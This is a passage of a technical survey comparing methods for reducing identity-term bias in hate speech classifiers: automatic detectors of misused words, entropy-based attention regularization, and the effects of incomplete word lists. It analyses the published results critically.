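| Words skewed towards hateful texts | get, youre, nerd, mom, yourself, kiss, basement, cant, donkey, urself, boi | lol, yo, my, ya, girl, wanna, gotta, dont, yall, yeah |
| Words that score as hateful alone | pissed, gotta, sexist, righteous, kitten, kidding, snake, wash, jew, dude | feelin, clap, lovin, gimme, goodnight, callin, tryin, screamin, cryin, doin |

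Few people would have put "basement" or "kitten" on a list of biased words, which supports searching the trained model for them. But "jew" and "girl" are the only clear identity terms among about 40 words. The detectors found many words that a classifier misreads, but hardly any of the words Dixon and colleagues had listed.

The skew detector's design explains some of this. It ranks words by frequency, which favours common words such as "get". It also ignores how common hateful texts are overall. About one Wikipedia comment in ten is toxic, so a word must be strongly associated with abuse to appear mostly in toxic comments. In a collection where most texts are hateful, almost any ordinary word passes. The presence of "my" and "yeah" suggests this happened with the tweets.

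The words from Twitter may still point to a real bias. Many are casual spellings, and some, such as "yall" and "tryin", are common in African-American English. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), which studies the same collection of tweets, starts from earlier evidence that public hate speech detectors give higher toxicity scores to posts in that dialect. A classifier can treat a group unfairly because of how its members write, and a list of identity terms does not include words like these.

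#### Replacing the detected words

Badjatiya and colleagues then corrected the training data by replacing each detected word with something more general. They tried its part of speech, a label such as PERSON for names, a randomly chosen word with a similar meaning, and a broader term from WordNet, a dictionary database that arranges words from specific to general. With WordNet, "Muslim" becomes "person", while "gay" first becomes "homosexual" and, one step further up, "person". But at the lowest setting, this method replaced "queer" with a slur for gay men.

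The best method overall used word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. It replaced each detected word with a placeholder whose embedding was the average of the word's own embedding and those of its nearest neighbours. This gave the classifier a rough indication of the kind of word without identifying the exact word.

On template sentences with the hand-picked identity terms, averaging embeddings reduced bias more than adding harmless examples, as Dixon and colleagues did. The sum, over all terms, of the gaps between each term's AUC and the overall AUC fell from 2.785 to 1.699 with added examples and to 0.629 with averaged embeddings. Ranking of ordinary Wikipedia comments barely changed, with an AUC of 0.957 before and 0.955 after. This is good evidence for the replacement method, but it does not test the detectors, because people had chosen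 the words.

Badjatiya and colleagues scored each detected word on its own for hate and measured how far the scores exceeded 0.5 on average. For the skewed Twitter words, the excess was 0.437 before correction, an average score of about 0.94. Averaged embeddings reduced the excess to zero, which is less impressive than it seems, since all the words then had the same score, presumably because the classifier saw the same placeholder for each.

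Results on handwritten examples were more mixed. The score for "are you a nerd?" dropped from 0.928 to 0.294, but "he is a gay" only dropped from 0.786 to 0.493, and a sentence describing a woman as African and Sikh still scored 0.535.

### Watching for misuse during training

Cai and colleagues wanted a detector that works while the classifier is still learning. The ideal method would compute the feature attribution of every word in every text, but the vocabulary of a modern language model runs to tens of thousands of words, and that would take far too long. They therefore begin with a cheap count. The false positive proportion of a word *w* is

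FPP(*w*) = FP ÷ (FP + FN + TP + TN),

where FP is the number of harmless texts with the word that the classifier flags, FN the number of hateful ones it misses, and TP and TN the numbers of hateful and harmless ones it gets right. Suppose 100 posts contain "immigrant", of which 5 are hateful. If the classifier flags 70 of the 95 harmless posts, the false positive proportion is 70 ÷ 100, or 0.70. The ordinary false positive rate divides by the harmless posts alone and would be 70 ÷ 95, or 0.74.

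Training proceeds in many small updates, called iterations. The detector checks each word as follows:

1. Every 50 iterations, record the word's false positive proportion.
2. Keep the latest ten records, which together span 500 iterations.
3. If at least seven of the ten exceed 0.65, make the word a candidate.
4. Compute the candidate's feature attribution with Sampling and Occlusion, the method that Kennedy and colleagues also used.
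5. If the attribution exceeds 0.45, put the word on the list.

The checks are repeated because a classifier often corrects an early mistake by itself. The attribution check is needed because a word can have a high false positive proportion only because it appears alongside a biased word. If "parade" occurred only in posts that also contain "gay", both words would have the same false positive proportion, even if the classifier reacted only to "gay". Blanking out "parade" would then hardly change the score, so the check would remove "parade" from the candidates. The first three steps leave only about 0.2% of the vocabulary, or some 60 words out of 30,000, which makes computing the attributions practical.

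The correction takes place in the middle of training. For the first 1,000 iterations the classifier trains normally while the detector builds its list, and a word that gets onto the list stays there. For the next 1,000 the list is frozen, and training minimises

*L*ᴱ = *L* + λ Σ |*ŷ* − *y*| · φ(*w*)².

This is the loss that Kennedy and colleagues used, with an added factor, |*ŷ* − *y*|, that is 1 when the classifier's prediction differs from the human label and 0 when they match. *L* is the ordinary classification loss, and λ (set to 0.1) is the strength of the penalty. A listed word with an attribution of 0.6 adds 0.1 × 0.36, or 0.036, to the loss for a post that the classifier gets wrong, and nothing for a post that it gets right. The classifier trains without the penalty for the last 1,000 iterations, although Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the bias could return.

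#### The two lists compared

They trained BERT on 22,036 posts from Gab and compared the detector's 32 words with the 25 that Kennedy and colleagues had chosen for posts from the same site.

| On which list | Words |
|---|---|
| Both (12) | Muslim, Muslims, Islam, Islamic, Jew, Jews, Jewish, gay, white, whites, black, blacks |
| Detector only (20) | immigrant, immigrants, migrants, African, left, leftist, liberal, liberals, Democrats, communist, racist, Nazi, terrorist, traitor, corrupt, slave, rap, gender, a slur for gay people, an expletive |
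| Manual list only (13) | woman, women, lesbian, transgender, homosexual, homosexuality, Mexican, Africans, brown, race, religion, Allah, Democrat |

The lists agree more than the counts suggest, because one has "African" where the other has "Africans", and one has "Democrats" where the other has "Democrat". The most useful words the detector found are "immigrant", "immigrants" and "migrants", which are neutral words for people whom Gab users often attack. It also found six political words, which someone thinking of race, religion and sexuality could easily leave off a list. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, in a passage quoted by Görge and colleagues, forbids discrimination based on political opinion, among other grounds.

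The other half of the new words is harder to defend as a list of biases, because calling someone a Nazi or a traitor is often abusive. Cai and colleagues reply that a classifier that overreacts to "Nazi" may block discussions of history, so they call their method a misuse detector rather than a bias detector. The reply is sensible, but it means the list mixes words the classifier should ignore with words it should give some weight, and the penalty treats them alike.

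Of the 13 missing words, "race" and "brown" were correctly left out, because BERT gave them little weight. Cai and colleagues accept that the classifier misused two others, "transgender" and "homosexual", although correcting the listed words also lowered the attributions of the missing ones.

#### Whether the automatic list worked better

The researchers trained each version of BERT ten times and tested it on 2,755 posts, 264 of them hateful. The last two columns are calculated from the average precision and recall, so they are approximate.

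| Version of BERT | Precision | Recall | F1 | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41.47 | 59.17 | 48.59 | 156 | 220 |
| Manual list, penalty throughout | 37.85 | 55.83 | 44.88 | 147 | 242 |
| Detected list, penalty in the middle stage | 45.08 | 52.53 | 48.02 | 139 | 169 |

With the detected list, BERT flagged about 50 fewer harmless posts than plain BERT and missed about 17 more hateful ones. The manual list did worse than no correction on every measure. But the manual-list version applied the penalty throughout training, while the detected-list version applied it for a third of the time and only to mistakes. Cai and colleagues mainly credit this looser schedule for the better result. Isolating the effect of the list would require running the manual list through the same three stages.

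The fairness comparison has a similar weakness. By the end of training, the average false positive proportion was close to 0 for the detected words and about 0.1 for the hand-picked ones. Each figure covers only the words on that version's list, so neither shows how the classifier treated words its list left out.

### What false positives cannot reveal

The false positive proportion for a word cannot exceed the share of posts containing it that are harmless. Suppose 90 of the 100 posts containing a word are hateful. Even if the classifier flags all 100 solely because of that word, and so wrongly flags all ten harmless posts, the false positive proportion is only 0.10. That is well below the threshold of 0.65, so the detector misses the word.

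The ceiling also excludes less extreme words. A word can score above 0.65 only if at least 65% of the texts containing it are harmless, which probably rules out "gay", "queer" and "homosexual" in the Wikipedia comments. The detector therefore cannot flag the words whose counts are most skewed toward hateful texts, which are the words most likely to become shortcuts. "Gay" got onto the Gab list because most Gab posts containing it were harmless.

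Cai and colleagues describe this gap as "right for wrong reasons". For example, a classifier may correctly flag a hateful post, but only because the post contains "transgender". They left such cases out because they saw no way to tell, without outside information, whether a correct prediction was made for good reasons. Their penalty does not affect these cases either, since it is zero whenever the prediction is correct.

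The example with 100 posts also undermines Cai and colleagues' proof that a word with an attribution above some threshold must also have a false positive proportion above that threshold, so that counting first would lose nothing. In the example, the word could raise the score of each of the ten harmless posts by 0.9 and still have a false positive proportion of 0.10. The mistake is in moving from how strongly a word affects the posts that the classifier wrongly flags to how many such posts there are. The count is a reasonable way to save time, but it can discard words that the attribution check would have kept.

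Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection*, rebuild the list after every pass through the training data to keep it up to date with the classifier. After each pass, they test the classifier on about 1,000 labelled posts from the place where it will be used, and collect the words with the highest attributions in the posts it gets wrong. They keep only words that also rank high across the training data, and penalise these during the next pass. Unlike the false positive proportion, this procedure also catches words that wrongly make a hateful post look harmless.

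Using the trained model to find biased words can miss some too. To protect real evidence of hate, Bose and colleagues don't penalize any word that also has a high attribution in posts the classifier correctly flags. That rule exempts insults, but it would also exempt "Muslim" if the word helped the classifier flag one truly hateful post.

Hand-made lists have no such gap, which may be why the two approaches worked best together. Bose and colleagues trained BERT on one dataset and tested it on another, for six pairs of datasets, and averaged the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts. Plain BERT averaged 57.3. Depending on the attribution method, the hand-made lists reached 57.6 to 58.8, the automatic list 58.4 to 58.9, and the combination 58.8 to 59.0. This ranking is plausible, but the differences are smaller than the typical variation between training runs.

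### Patterns proposed by a language model

A language model can group related words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "bisexual", which counting words separately cannot do. Ravuru and Srivastava used this ability to look for shortcuts in text classifiers. They showed GPT-4o small batches of comments, without the toxicity labels, and asked it for surface features that should not matter to the task. Each feature had to be a short test that a computer can run on any text, such as whether the text contains one of several given words.

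GPT-4o produced 1,695 candidate patterns from 5,000 comments in a version of the data released by Borkan and colleagues. Removing duplicates and faulty tests left 223. The researchers then checked which patterns occurred more often with one label than chance would explain, repeated the check on comments they had set aside, and kept the ten with the best scores.

The classifier may not use every pattern that is common in toxic comments, so a further experiment tested which ones BERT relied on. GPT-4o rewrote comments to remove a pattern without changing whether the comment was toxic, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the rewrites. If BERT's toxicity score dropped, it had been relying on the pattern. A person reviewed 50 of the rewritten comments and agreed that 49 had kept their original label.

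| Pattern | Drop in BERT's toxicity score after removal (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" | 66.8 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | 52.1 |
| Terms about racism or supremacy | 49.5 |
| Sexual orientation terms | 49.4 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | 48.5 |
| Social issues such as racism and sexism | 48.3 |
| Mentions of race or ethnicity | 46.3 |
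| Religious keywords | 43.0 |
| Frequent use of "you" | 39.7 |
| Interjections | 24.3 |

The sizes are upper limits, because one rewriting often removed several patterns at once, but this detector still did far better on identity than the earlier ones. Six of the ten patterns contain identity words, and they cover six of the eight groups that human raters had marked in the data. The missing groups are men and women. The Gab detector also missed "woman" and "women", so such methods may regularly have this weakness. The omission may also be correct, because forum comments about women were less often toxic than those about homosexual people, so classifiers may be less biased on those words. The detector's output alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

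For comparison, Ravuru and Srivastava listed the ten single words with the strongest statistical link to the label. All ten were insults, and none named any of the eight groups. The skew detector of Badjatiya and colleagues had nearly the same problem on Wikipedia. A comment containing "idiot" is usually toxic, but most comments that mention a group are harmless, even when that group attracts more abuse than others. Ranking words by skew therefore puts insults first and identity terms too far down to make a short list.

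The patterns also helped correct the classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to pick balanced sets of comments and retrained only BERT's last layer on these. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on either the toxic or the harmless comments about any one of the eight groups, rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. This is about the same as the 70.1% earlier researchers reached with groups labelled by people. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Skewed single words that passed the same statistical tests raised worst-group accuracy to 68.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on the language model.

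With a different correction method the order reversed, and the single words scored 69.3% to the patterns' 66.0%. For all eight groups, finding more identity words with the patterns made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments but also made it miss more toxic ones.

### Where human judgement comes back

One objection to all these detectors is that they are less automatic than they look, because they rely on human labels to decide whether a flagged text counts as a false positive. If raters wrongly mark harmless posts about gay people as hateful, a classifier that copies them makes no mistakes according to the labels, and "gay" never becomes a candidate biased word.

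Setting the thresholds also takes judgement. Cai and colleagues chose theirs, 0.65 and 0.45, by grid search, trying many combinations and keeping the best. They note that high thresholds overlook biases and that low ones let in irrelevant words and may damage performance. A person who writes a list faces the same choice between omission and over-inclusion, word by word. When Cai and colleagues raised both thresholds for another experiment, their list shrank from 32 words to six, losing "gay", "black" and "immigrant".

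The hardest judgement is telling slurs and insults, which are evidence of abuse, from identity terms, which are not. Badjatiya and colleagues recommend using a dictionary of abusive words to keep obvious insults out of the correction. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* likewise set aside the words in a hate speech lexicon before examining which features had misled a classifier. The remaining features included "@", "you", "white" and "trash", and a person still has to notice that the last two probably came from the same insult.

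Ravuru and Srivastava used no such dictionary, and their strongest "spurious" pattern was the one for insults like "idiot". They report that their check works as a safeguard because it rejected every pattern it tested on film reviews, where words such as "terrible" are relevant to the task. By the same reasoning, it should have rejected insults in a toxicity test. The check measures whether a classifier uses a word. No experiment on the classifier can show whether it should, so someone has to decide, even if only by writing the instructions for a language model.

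Detection is still useful, because a person can look through 32 proposed words in a few minutes and may find some, such as "migrants", that nobody thought to list. Görge and colleagues also combine automatic proposals with human review when they build word lists for cleaning training data. People name the groups, and a language model proposes words for each over several runs. A program then drops the words that never occur in the texts, and people review the rest against written criteria. For instance, a word must clearly refer to one group and must not be a stereotype or a personal name. Their lists describe the data, though, and they don't use a classifier to choose the words.

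Reviewing a detector's proposals can remove words but cannot supply the ones it missed. The detector is especially likely to miss words for small groups, because it needs enough examples. Bose and colleagues leave rare words out of their ranking, so a person would still have to add a term as rare as "bisexual" is in the Wikipedia comments.

The closest evidence for the language models that now do this work comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared 16 ways of computing feature attributions on BERT and newer models such as Qwen3-4B to see which best identifies biased predictions. They called a prediction biased if replacing the group in the text with another changed the score. The best methods gave identity words high attributions in the texts where this swap changed the score, and they did so more reliably than a language model asked to judge the bias itself. Plain occlusion worked best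 for BERT, while methods based on the size of a word's gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to that word, worked best for Qwen3-4B. These results support using attributions to check suspected words. But Wang and colleagues looked only at words in their fixed vocabulary and left out texts with slurs, so their results don't show whether attributions could find a biased word that nobody had listed.

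## The case for training without any word list

Whether experts write a word list or a program builds one by searching a trained classifier for biased words, the correction covers only the words on the list. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) object to both kinds of list in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*. A classifier corrected for "woman" and "wife" keeps whatever bias it has about religion, so engineers must know in advance which vulnerable groups their data mention. New data may mention other groups, and engineers cannot always retrain the classifier.

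They also point out that lists can distort testing. If researchers add harmless training texts that mention certain identity terms, and the template test set contains the same terms, the correction will look more effective than it is.

Entropy-based Attention Regularization (EAR) is an alternative to word lists that discourages the classifier from relying heavily on any single word. A biased classifier might flag the sentence "As a Muslim woman, I agree" purely because it contains "Muslim" and "woman". The argument for EAR is that if the classifier had to draw on the whole sentence, neither word could decide the result, and nobody would need to have thought of either word beforehand.

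### How the penalty works

BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers and revises these numbers in twelve layers. In each layer, the new version of a word is a weighted mix of the current versions of all the words in the text, including itself. The weights, called attention, lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. In "the river bank flooded", a large weight on "river" would help give "bank" the right meaning. BERT also puts a marker in front of the text and calculates the final score from the marker's last version.

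EAR measures how widely each word's attention spreads, using entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a set of probabilities is distributed. The calculation for one word in one layer has three steps:

1. Each layer computes several sets of attention weights in parallel, one for each "attention head". Average them, so that *a*′ⱼ is the mean weight on word *j*.
2. Apply a softmax, which turns any set of numbers into shares that add up to 1: *a*ⱼ = exp(*a*′ⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(*a*′ₖ).
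3. Compute the entropy: *H* = −Σ *a*ⱼ log *a*ⱼ.

Averaging *H* over all the words and markers in the text gives one number for each layer, *H*ˡ. The training loss is then

*L* = *L*꜀ − α Σ *H*ˡ,

where *L*꜀ is the ordinary classification loss and the sum runs over the layers. Training reduces *L*, so the minus sign pushes the entropy up. Attanasio and colleagues set α to 0.01 after trying values from 0.0001 to 1.

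BERT already applies a softmax to produce the attention weights, and their average still adds up to 1. Step 2 therefore applies a second softmax, which changes the numbers a great deal, as an example with four words shows.

| Attention weights | Entropy of these weights | Weights after the second softmax | Entropy EAR uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 |
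| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.168 | 0.465, 0.178, 0.178, 0.178 | 1.278 |

Without the second softmax, entropy would run from 0, when all the attention falls on one word, to 1.386. With it, entropy can't fall below about 1.268, so the penalty varies within a narrow range. The range shrinks as texts get longer, to only about 0.03 for a text of 30 words. For a text of that length, with twelve layers and α at 0.01, going from the narrowest possible attention to the widest lowers the loss by less than 0.004, while an undecided prediction adds about 0.69 to the loss. The penalty is therefore very weak, though even a small one can matter if it pushes the same way at every update.

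Averaging the attention heads weakens the penalty further. If four heads each put all their weight on a different word of a four-word text, the average is perfectly even and the penalty is at its minimum, although each head attends to only one word.

Wide attention also does not rule out reliance on single words. Simple classifiers that add up a weight for every word use the whole text and still learn that "gay" signals abuse. In BERT, a word with a modest share of the attention can still change the score a lot if its vector has large values.

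### What EAR achieved in 2022

Attanasio and colleagues tested EAR on three datasets. Two concern misogyny. One has 5,000 English tweets, with template sentences built from 12 words for women, and the other has 6,000 Italian texts, with templates built from 18 words. The third dataset has 5,647 English tweets attacking many kinds of people, paired with the template sentences of Dixon and colleagues. Attanasio's team trained each classifier ten times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

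The baselines are plain BERT and BERT with the list-based penalty of Kennedy and colleagues. The table's AUC scores come from the template sentences and its F1 scores from ordinary test texts, all in per cent. Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts, weighted by how common each kind is.

| Dataset | Version of BERT | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | Weighted F1 | F1 for hateful texts |
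|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English misogyny | Plain | 70.97 | 66.62 | 69.60 | 70.21 |
| | List-based penalty | 78.11 | 76.60 | 57.39 | 60.47 |
| | EAR | 80.08 | 75.18 | 70.90 | 70.83 |
| Italian misogyny | Plain | 47.30 | 47.54 | 81.57 | 83.56 |
| | EAR | 48.59 | 48.65 | 83.29 | 84.68 |
| Many targets | Plain | 69.38 | 67.12 | 64.70 | 70.14 |
| | EAR | 74.31 | 71.25 | 83.05 | 91.88 |

EAR had its best result on the English misogyny data. It ranked the template sentences much better than plain BERT for all 12 words, and did slightly better on ordinary tweets. Both other versions misclassified a #metoo tweet in which a woman described herself as a victim of rape and abuse, but EAR classified it correctly.

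The list-based penalty beat EAR by 1.4 points on both BPSN AUC and BNSP AUC, but these are really one result. Averaged over all the terms, both measures cover the same pairs of toxic and harmless sentences, so they are equal whenever each term has the same number of sentences. The lead is also small compared with the variation between runs, which Attanasio and colleagues put at a standard deviation of 37% for the list-based penalty and 13% for EAR. The difference is clearer on ordinary tweets, where the list-based penalty lowered weighted F1 by 12 points. Its scores also fell sharply when the researchers removed two words from its list.

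The Italian results are weak evidence about bias. Both versions had a subgroup AUC below 50, which is worse than guessing, so neither could tell hateful template sentences from harmless ones, even though both did well on real texts. EAR's gain of about one point in subgroup AUC therefore has no practical significance.

On the tweets with many targets, EAR raised every score, with weighted F1 up 18 points, but it did no better than a program that flagged every tweet. Because 88% of these tweets are hateful, such a program would get a weighted F1 of about 83 and an F1 for hateful texts of about 94. The F1 scores on the template sentences imply a similar problem: plain BERT passed roughly three quarters of the harmless sentences and caught about a third of the hateful ones, while BERT with EAR passed only about 7% of the harmless sentences and caught nearly all the hateful ones. EAR ranked the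 sentences better, as measured by AUC, but at the threshold used it would have produced far more of the false positives that were the original complaint than plain BERT did.

Another reason to doubt that the penalty caused the gains is that the EAR version probably trained about three times as long as plain BERT. Attanasio and colleagues trained BERT with EAR for 20 full passes through the data, but their general recipe ended training once results on held-out data stopped improving. Ten runs took 22 hours with EAR and 7 hours with plain BERT, although the penalty itself adds little computing time. Training plain BERT for 20 passes as well would have separated the effect of the penalty from that of longer training.

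### The words that attention exposes

Attention entropy can also show which words a classifier has learned to treat in isolation. Attanasio and colleagues trained BERT without the EAR penalty, ran the training texts through it again and averaged the entropy for each word that occurs in more than 1% of the texts. BERT uses the least context for the words with the lowest entropy.

For English misogyny, the ten lowest were "girls", "stupid", "shut", "trying" and six obscenities or sexual insults. The ten for Italian included three forms of the word for "beautiful", presumably because harassers often comment on women's looks. The tweets with many targets produced mostly racial and homophobic slurs, along with "shut" and "okay".

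"Girls" is the only neutral name for a social group among these 30 words. Most of the words are insults, as they are in the output of detectors that search trained classifiers for misused words. Attanasio and colleagues explain that this happens because a word's context narrows as the labels of the texts containing it become more one-sided. In one dataset, 96% of the texts containing "shut" were hateful.

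The researchers warn against treating these words as a finished list. The output depends on the task, the data and the model, so it can omit important words and include harmless ones that are common in the sample. They recommend using the words as a starting point for finding problems in the data or the classifier, and advise against building new models from them alone. They also mention a small risk that someone could use the technique to extract private information or profile vulnerable groups.

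### Later tests

In *Should We Attend More or Less?*, Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023) challenge the premise that spreading a classifier's attention over more words makes it fairer. This helps if the classifier concentrates on stereotyped words, but if it concentrates on harmless ones, spreading its attention can bring the stereotyped words in.

To test this, they trained BERT and RoBERTa on three datasets, then widened or narrowed the models' attention without further training. They looked for the setting that most reduced the effect of swapping gender words in template sentences while keeping the loss in AUC below 3%. For BERT, wider attention was best on all three datasets. For RoBERTa, narrower attention was best on tweets about sexism and on the Wikipedia comments, and wider attention on Jigsaw's larger collection.

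They also trained all six combinations of model and dataset with EAR. Their fairness score is 1 when swapping gender words leaves the share of flagged sentences unchanged, and lower otherwise. EAR changed this score by between −3.30% and +0.27%, and the only gain was smaller than its standard deviation. Adding gender-swapped copies of the training texts, which requires a list of gender words, improved the score in all six cases, by 0.79% to 2.22%. Their own method, which adjusts attention after training, also improved the score every time, but choosing its setting required gender words too.

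Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2025, training every version of BERT and RoBERTa for the same five passes. They measured how much a classifier's confidence in its prediction changed, on average, when they replaced the group mentioned in a text with another. EAR reduced this change in 2 of 12 cases on forum comments and in 6 of 12 on a related collection from Jigsaw. Training on texts with swapped group words reduced it in all 24 cases. For BERT and race on the forum comments, the average change was 3.17 points before any correction, 2.95 with EAR and 0.50 with swapped group words.

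The swapping method had an advantage here because it trains the classifier on the kind of change that the test measures. But on the same comments, it widened the gap in false positive rates between black and white from 0.50 to 5.88 points. EAR left that gap almost unchanged, at 0.99, and kept accuracy slightly above plain BERT's. EAR's side effects were mild, but so was its correction, and on most of these tests it hardly corrected anything.

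EAR has become easier to use, however. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) includes it in a free software package and recommends it as an appealing option after testing it with BERT on nine general language tasks. With EAR, BERT's average score on those tasks rose from 77.4 to 78.8, and an average measure of how closely it ties men to mathematics and women to the arts fell from 0.244 to 0.049.

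Neither average is strong evidence for EAR. The whole performance gain comes from one task, where the score rose from 38.0 to 53.5. Across the others, BERT did equally well with and without EAR. The gender measure can be positive or negative, and its average is low because a strong negative association on one task (−0.762) cancels positive ones on others. Ignoring the signs, the average association is 0.247 with EAR and 0.244 without it. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that firmer conclusions need repeated runs.

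BLIND, another method in the package that needs no group information, did better on the gender measure. It trains a small helper network to predict which texts the main model will get right, and gives those texts less weight, on the theory that easy successes often come from shortcuts. The average association, ignoring sign, was 0.09 with BLIND and 0.25 without it on the eight tasks with both results. The experiment did not include hate speech.

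#### Newer models

These comparisons used BERT and RoBERTa. Wang and colleagues also studied a Llama model and two Qwen models from 2024 and 2025, but did not train them with EAR. The instruction to be fair that narrowed the gaps between groups for Qwen3-4B also made all three models' verdicts less sensitive to changes in which group a text mentioned. This held for race, gender and religion on both datasets. Asking a model to imagine a world without such bias worked less reliably and sometimes made the results worse.

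The instruction comes closest to correcting current models without a word list, but someone still has to decide which kinds of bias it mentions. It also leaves large gaps in some models. With Qwen3-8B, the gap in false positive rates between religious groups on the forum comments was still 28.60 points, down from 42.05.

### Where EAR fits among current methods

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Bias Mitigation Methods for Hate Speech Detection* (Fillies, Wawerek and Paschke, 2025) reviews 83 publications and sorts the corrections in them into twelve strategies. It also records which strategies require information about protected attributes, such as age, skin colour or religion. This information is hard to get, and using it in a classifier can cause legal trouble.

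| What the strategy changes | Usable without protected attributes | Needs protected attributes |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the texts | replacing words; swapping identity terms; generating new texts | |
| The mix of texts and labels | giving some texts more weight | adding or removing texts; correcting labels |
| The classifier | | changing the training loss; training against a second model that guesses the group; combining several classifiers; adjusting the verdicts |
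| Information about the system | explaining decisions; adding outside data | |

EAR does not fit neatly into this scheme. Fillies and colleagues list it both under changes to the training loss, which they say require protected attributes, and under explaining decisions, which does not. EAR needs no protected attributes, so the first category's requirement does not apply to it.

The column of strategies that need no protected attributes also includes methods that need a word list. Swapping identity terms belongs there because nobody has to record which group each text concerns, but somebody still has to choose the words to swap. An engineer without group labels can therefore choose among many methods, but far fewer if they also want to avoid a word list. Those few include EAR, BLIND and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues,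 dropout made verdicts less sensitive to swapped groups in roughly half the cases.

### No group, no guarantee

A method that does not distinguish groups cannot guarantee that it will protect any of them. Suppose 100 harmless texts contain "deaf" and another 100 contain "Canadian". One classifier wrongly gives 20 of the "deaf" texts a score of 0.9 and correctly gives all the other texts 0.1. A second classifier makes the same mistake on 10 texts of each kind. Both have the same classification loss and, if their attention spreads equally widely, the same EAR penalty. Training therefore does not favour the second classifier, although its false positive rate is 10% for both words and the first one's is 20% for "deaf" and 0% for "Canadian". A penalty on the word "deaf" could distinguish between the two classifiers.

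Supporters of EAR can reply that a list guarantees no benefit to the groups it omits and little to those it includes. The balancing by Dixon and colleagues left most of the differences between their 51 terms. If a general method reduces reliance on every word, even a group nobody thought of gets some benefit. But the later experiments mostly found that EAR did not reliably reduce bias for the groups that researchers do test, which weakens this argument. The 2022 evidence for individual words covers only terms for women.

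An engineer cannot infer equal treatment from good overall results either. The four language models in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* also averaged 92% to 95% accuracy across the hateful and harmless texts in a second collection, which would meet the usual standard for use in research. The differences between groups appeared only when the researchers swapped the group in each sentence, and they had to name all seven groups to do that.

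## What happens when the list leaves a word out

Correcting a classifier with a word list does not directly change how it treats a word the list omits. The harm from the omission depends on how training on the listed words affects the omitted one. The classifier may keep misusing the omitted word as before, rely on it more in place of the listed words, or rely on it less because it resembles one of them. Researchers have found some evidence for each outcome.

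### Words that nobody thought to list

Cai and colleagues trained BERT on Gab posts without any correction and compared the feature attributions of words on Kennedy and colleagues' manual list with those of words missing from it. Some neutral group names missing from the list pushed BERT towards "hateful", while some listed words had little effect. The team's detector later flagged "immigrant" because the word's attribution exceeded 0.45, which is enough to raise a harmless post's hate score from 0.1 to 0.55 and make it a false positive.

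Cai and colleagues measured these attributions in an uncorrected classifier, so they show only how biased it already was on the omitted words. These results do not establish the paper's conclusion that omission can "undoubtedly strengthen specific biases". To show that, the researchers would have had to correct the listed words and find that the attribution of a word like "immigrant" had gone up. They did train BERT with the manual list, but they tracked attributions only for the words on it.

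### A list without "woman"

Attanasio and colleagues tested the effect of leaving words out, using explanation regularisation (the penalty on listed words) and Kennedy and colleagues' list. They trained BERT on English tweets labelled for misogyny, first with the full list and then without "woman" and "women", the only listed words that occur in their template sentences. The second version simulates a list that omits the group the data are about. All scores are percentages averaged over ten runs.

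| Version of BERT | Subgroup AUC, templates | BPSN AUC, templates | Weighted F1, templates | Weighted F1, ordinary tweets | F1 for misogynous tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.97 | 66.62 | 58.19 | 69.60 | 70.21 |
| Full list | 78.11 | 76.60 | 51.88 | 57.39 | 60.47 |
| List without "woman" and "women" | 68.58 | 67.38 | 38.49 | 51.14 | 43.65 |

Deleting two words from the list turned a gain in subgroup AUC into a loss, with the classifier scoring 2.4 points below uncorrected BERT. On BPSN AUC, the classifier with the shortened list still scored 0.8 points above uncorrected BERT, so we can't tell from the template rankings whether an incomplete list is worse than no list. On ordinary tweets, the shortened list clearly did worse than no list, but so did the full list.

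Attanasio and colleagues briefly attribute the penalty's poor results to its focus on specific words such as "woman", which they say makes the classifier overfit to other peculiarities of the training data. The idea is that training still has to reduce the classification loss, so a classifier that loses one clue will rely more on others. Suppose a simple classifier adds up a weight for each word and flags tweets that total at least 2. If many misogynous tweets contain both "woman" and "wife", it might give each word a weight of 1. If the penalty's list includes "woman" but not "wife", pushing the weight of "woman" to 0 forces "wife" up to 2, and a harmless tweet about someone's wife scores twice as high as before.

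That can happen, but it is a poor explanation for the results of the missing-word test. Most of the remaining words name religions, races or sexual orientations, and are probably rare in tweets about women. Correcting for them should have shifted little reliance onto other words, so the classifier should have behaved much like BERT with no correction. Instead, its weighted F1 on ordinary tweets was 18 points lower. A classifier that relied too heavily on words for women would also flag too many harmless tweets. But the F1 scores imply that deleting the two words from the list slightly raised its F1 on harmless tweets, from about 55 to 58, and lowered its F1 on misogynous tweets from 60 to 44.

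Unstable training is a more likely cause. A classifier that gives every template sentence the same label gets a weighted F1 of 33.3. Classifiers trained with the shortened list averaged only 38.5 over ten runs, so some of them may have barely distinguished the sentences. Attanasio and colleagues do not say which score their standard deviation of 37% describes, but if it means 37 points of AUC, the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 12 points, which is larger than the 9.5-point drop in subgroup AUC. They also kept the settings that Kennedy and colleagues had chosen for a dataset about six times as large.

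The full list also gave a surprising result. It includes only two of the twelve words for women in the template sentences, "woman" and "women", and leaves out the other ten, such as "girl", "wife", "mother" and "she". Yet the average subgroup AUC over all twelve rose by 7.1 points. If only those two words had improved, each would have had to gain about 43 points, which is impossible for a word that started above 57. So unless they started with very low scores or the gain was noise, correcting them also helped some of the ten unlisted words.

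### Thirty-five words listed and twelve held back

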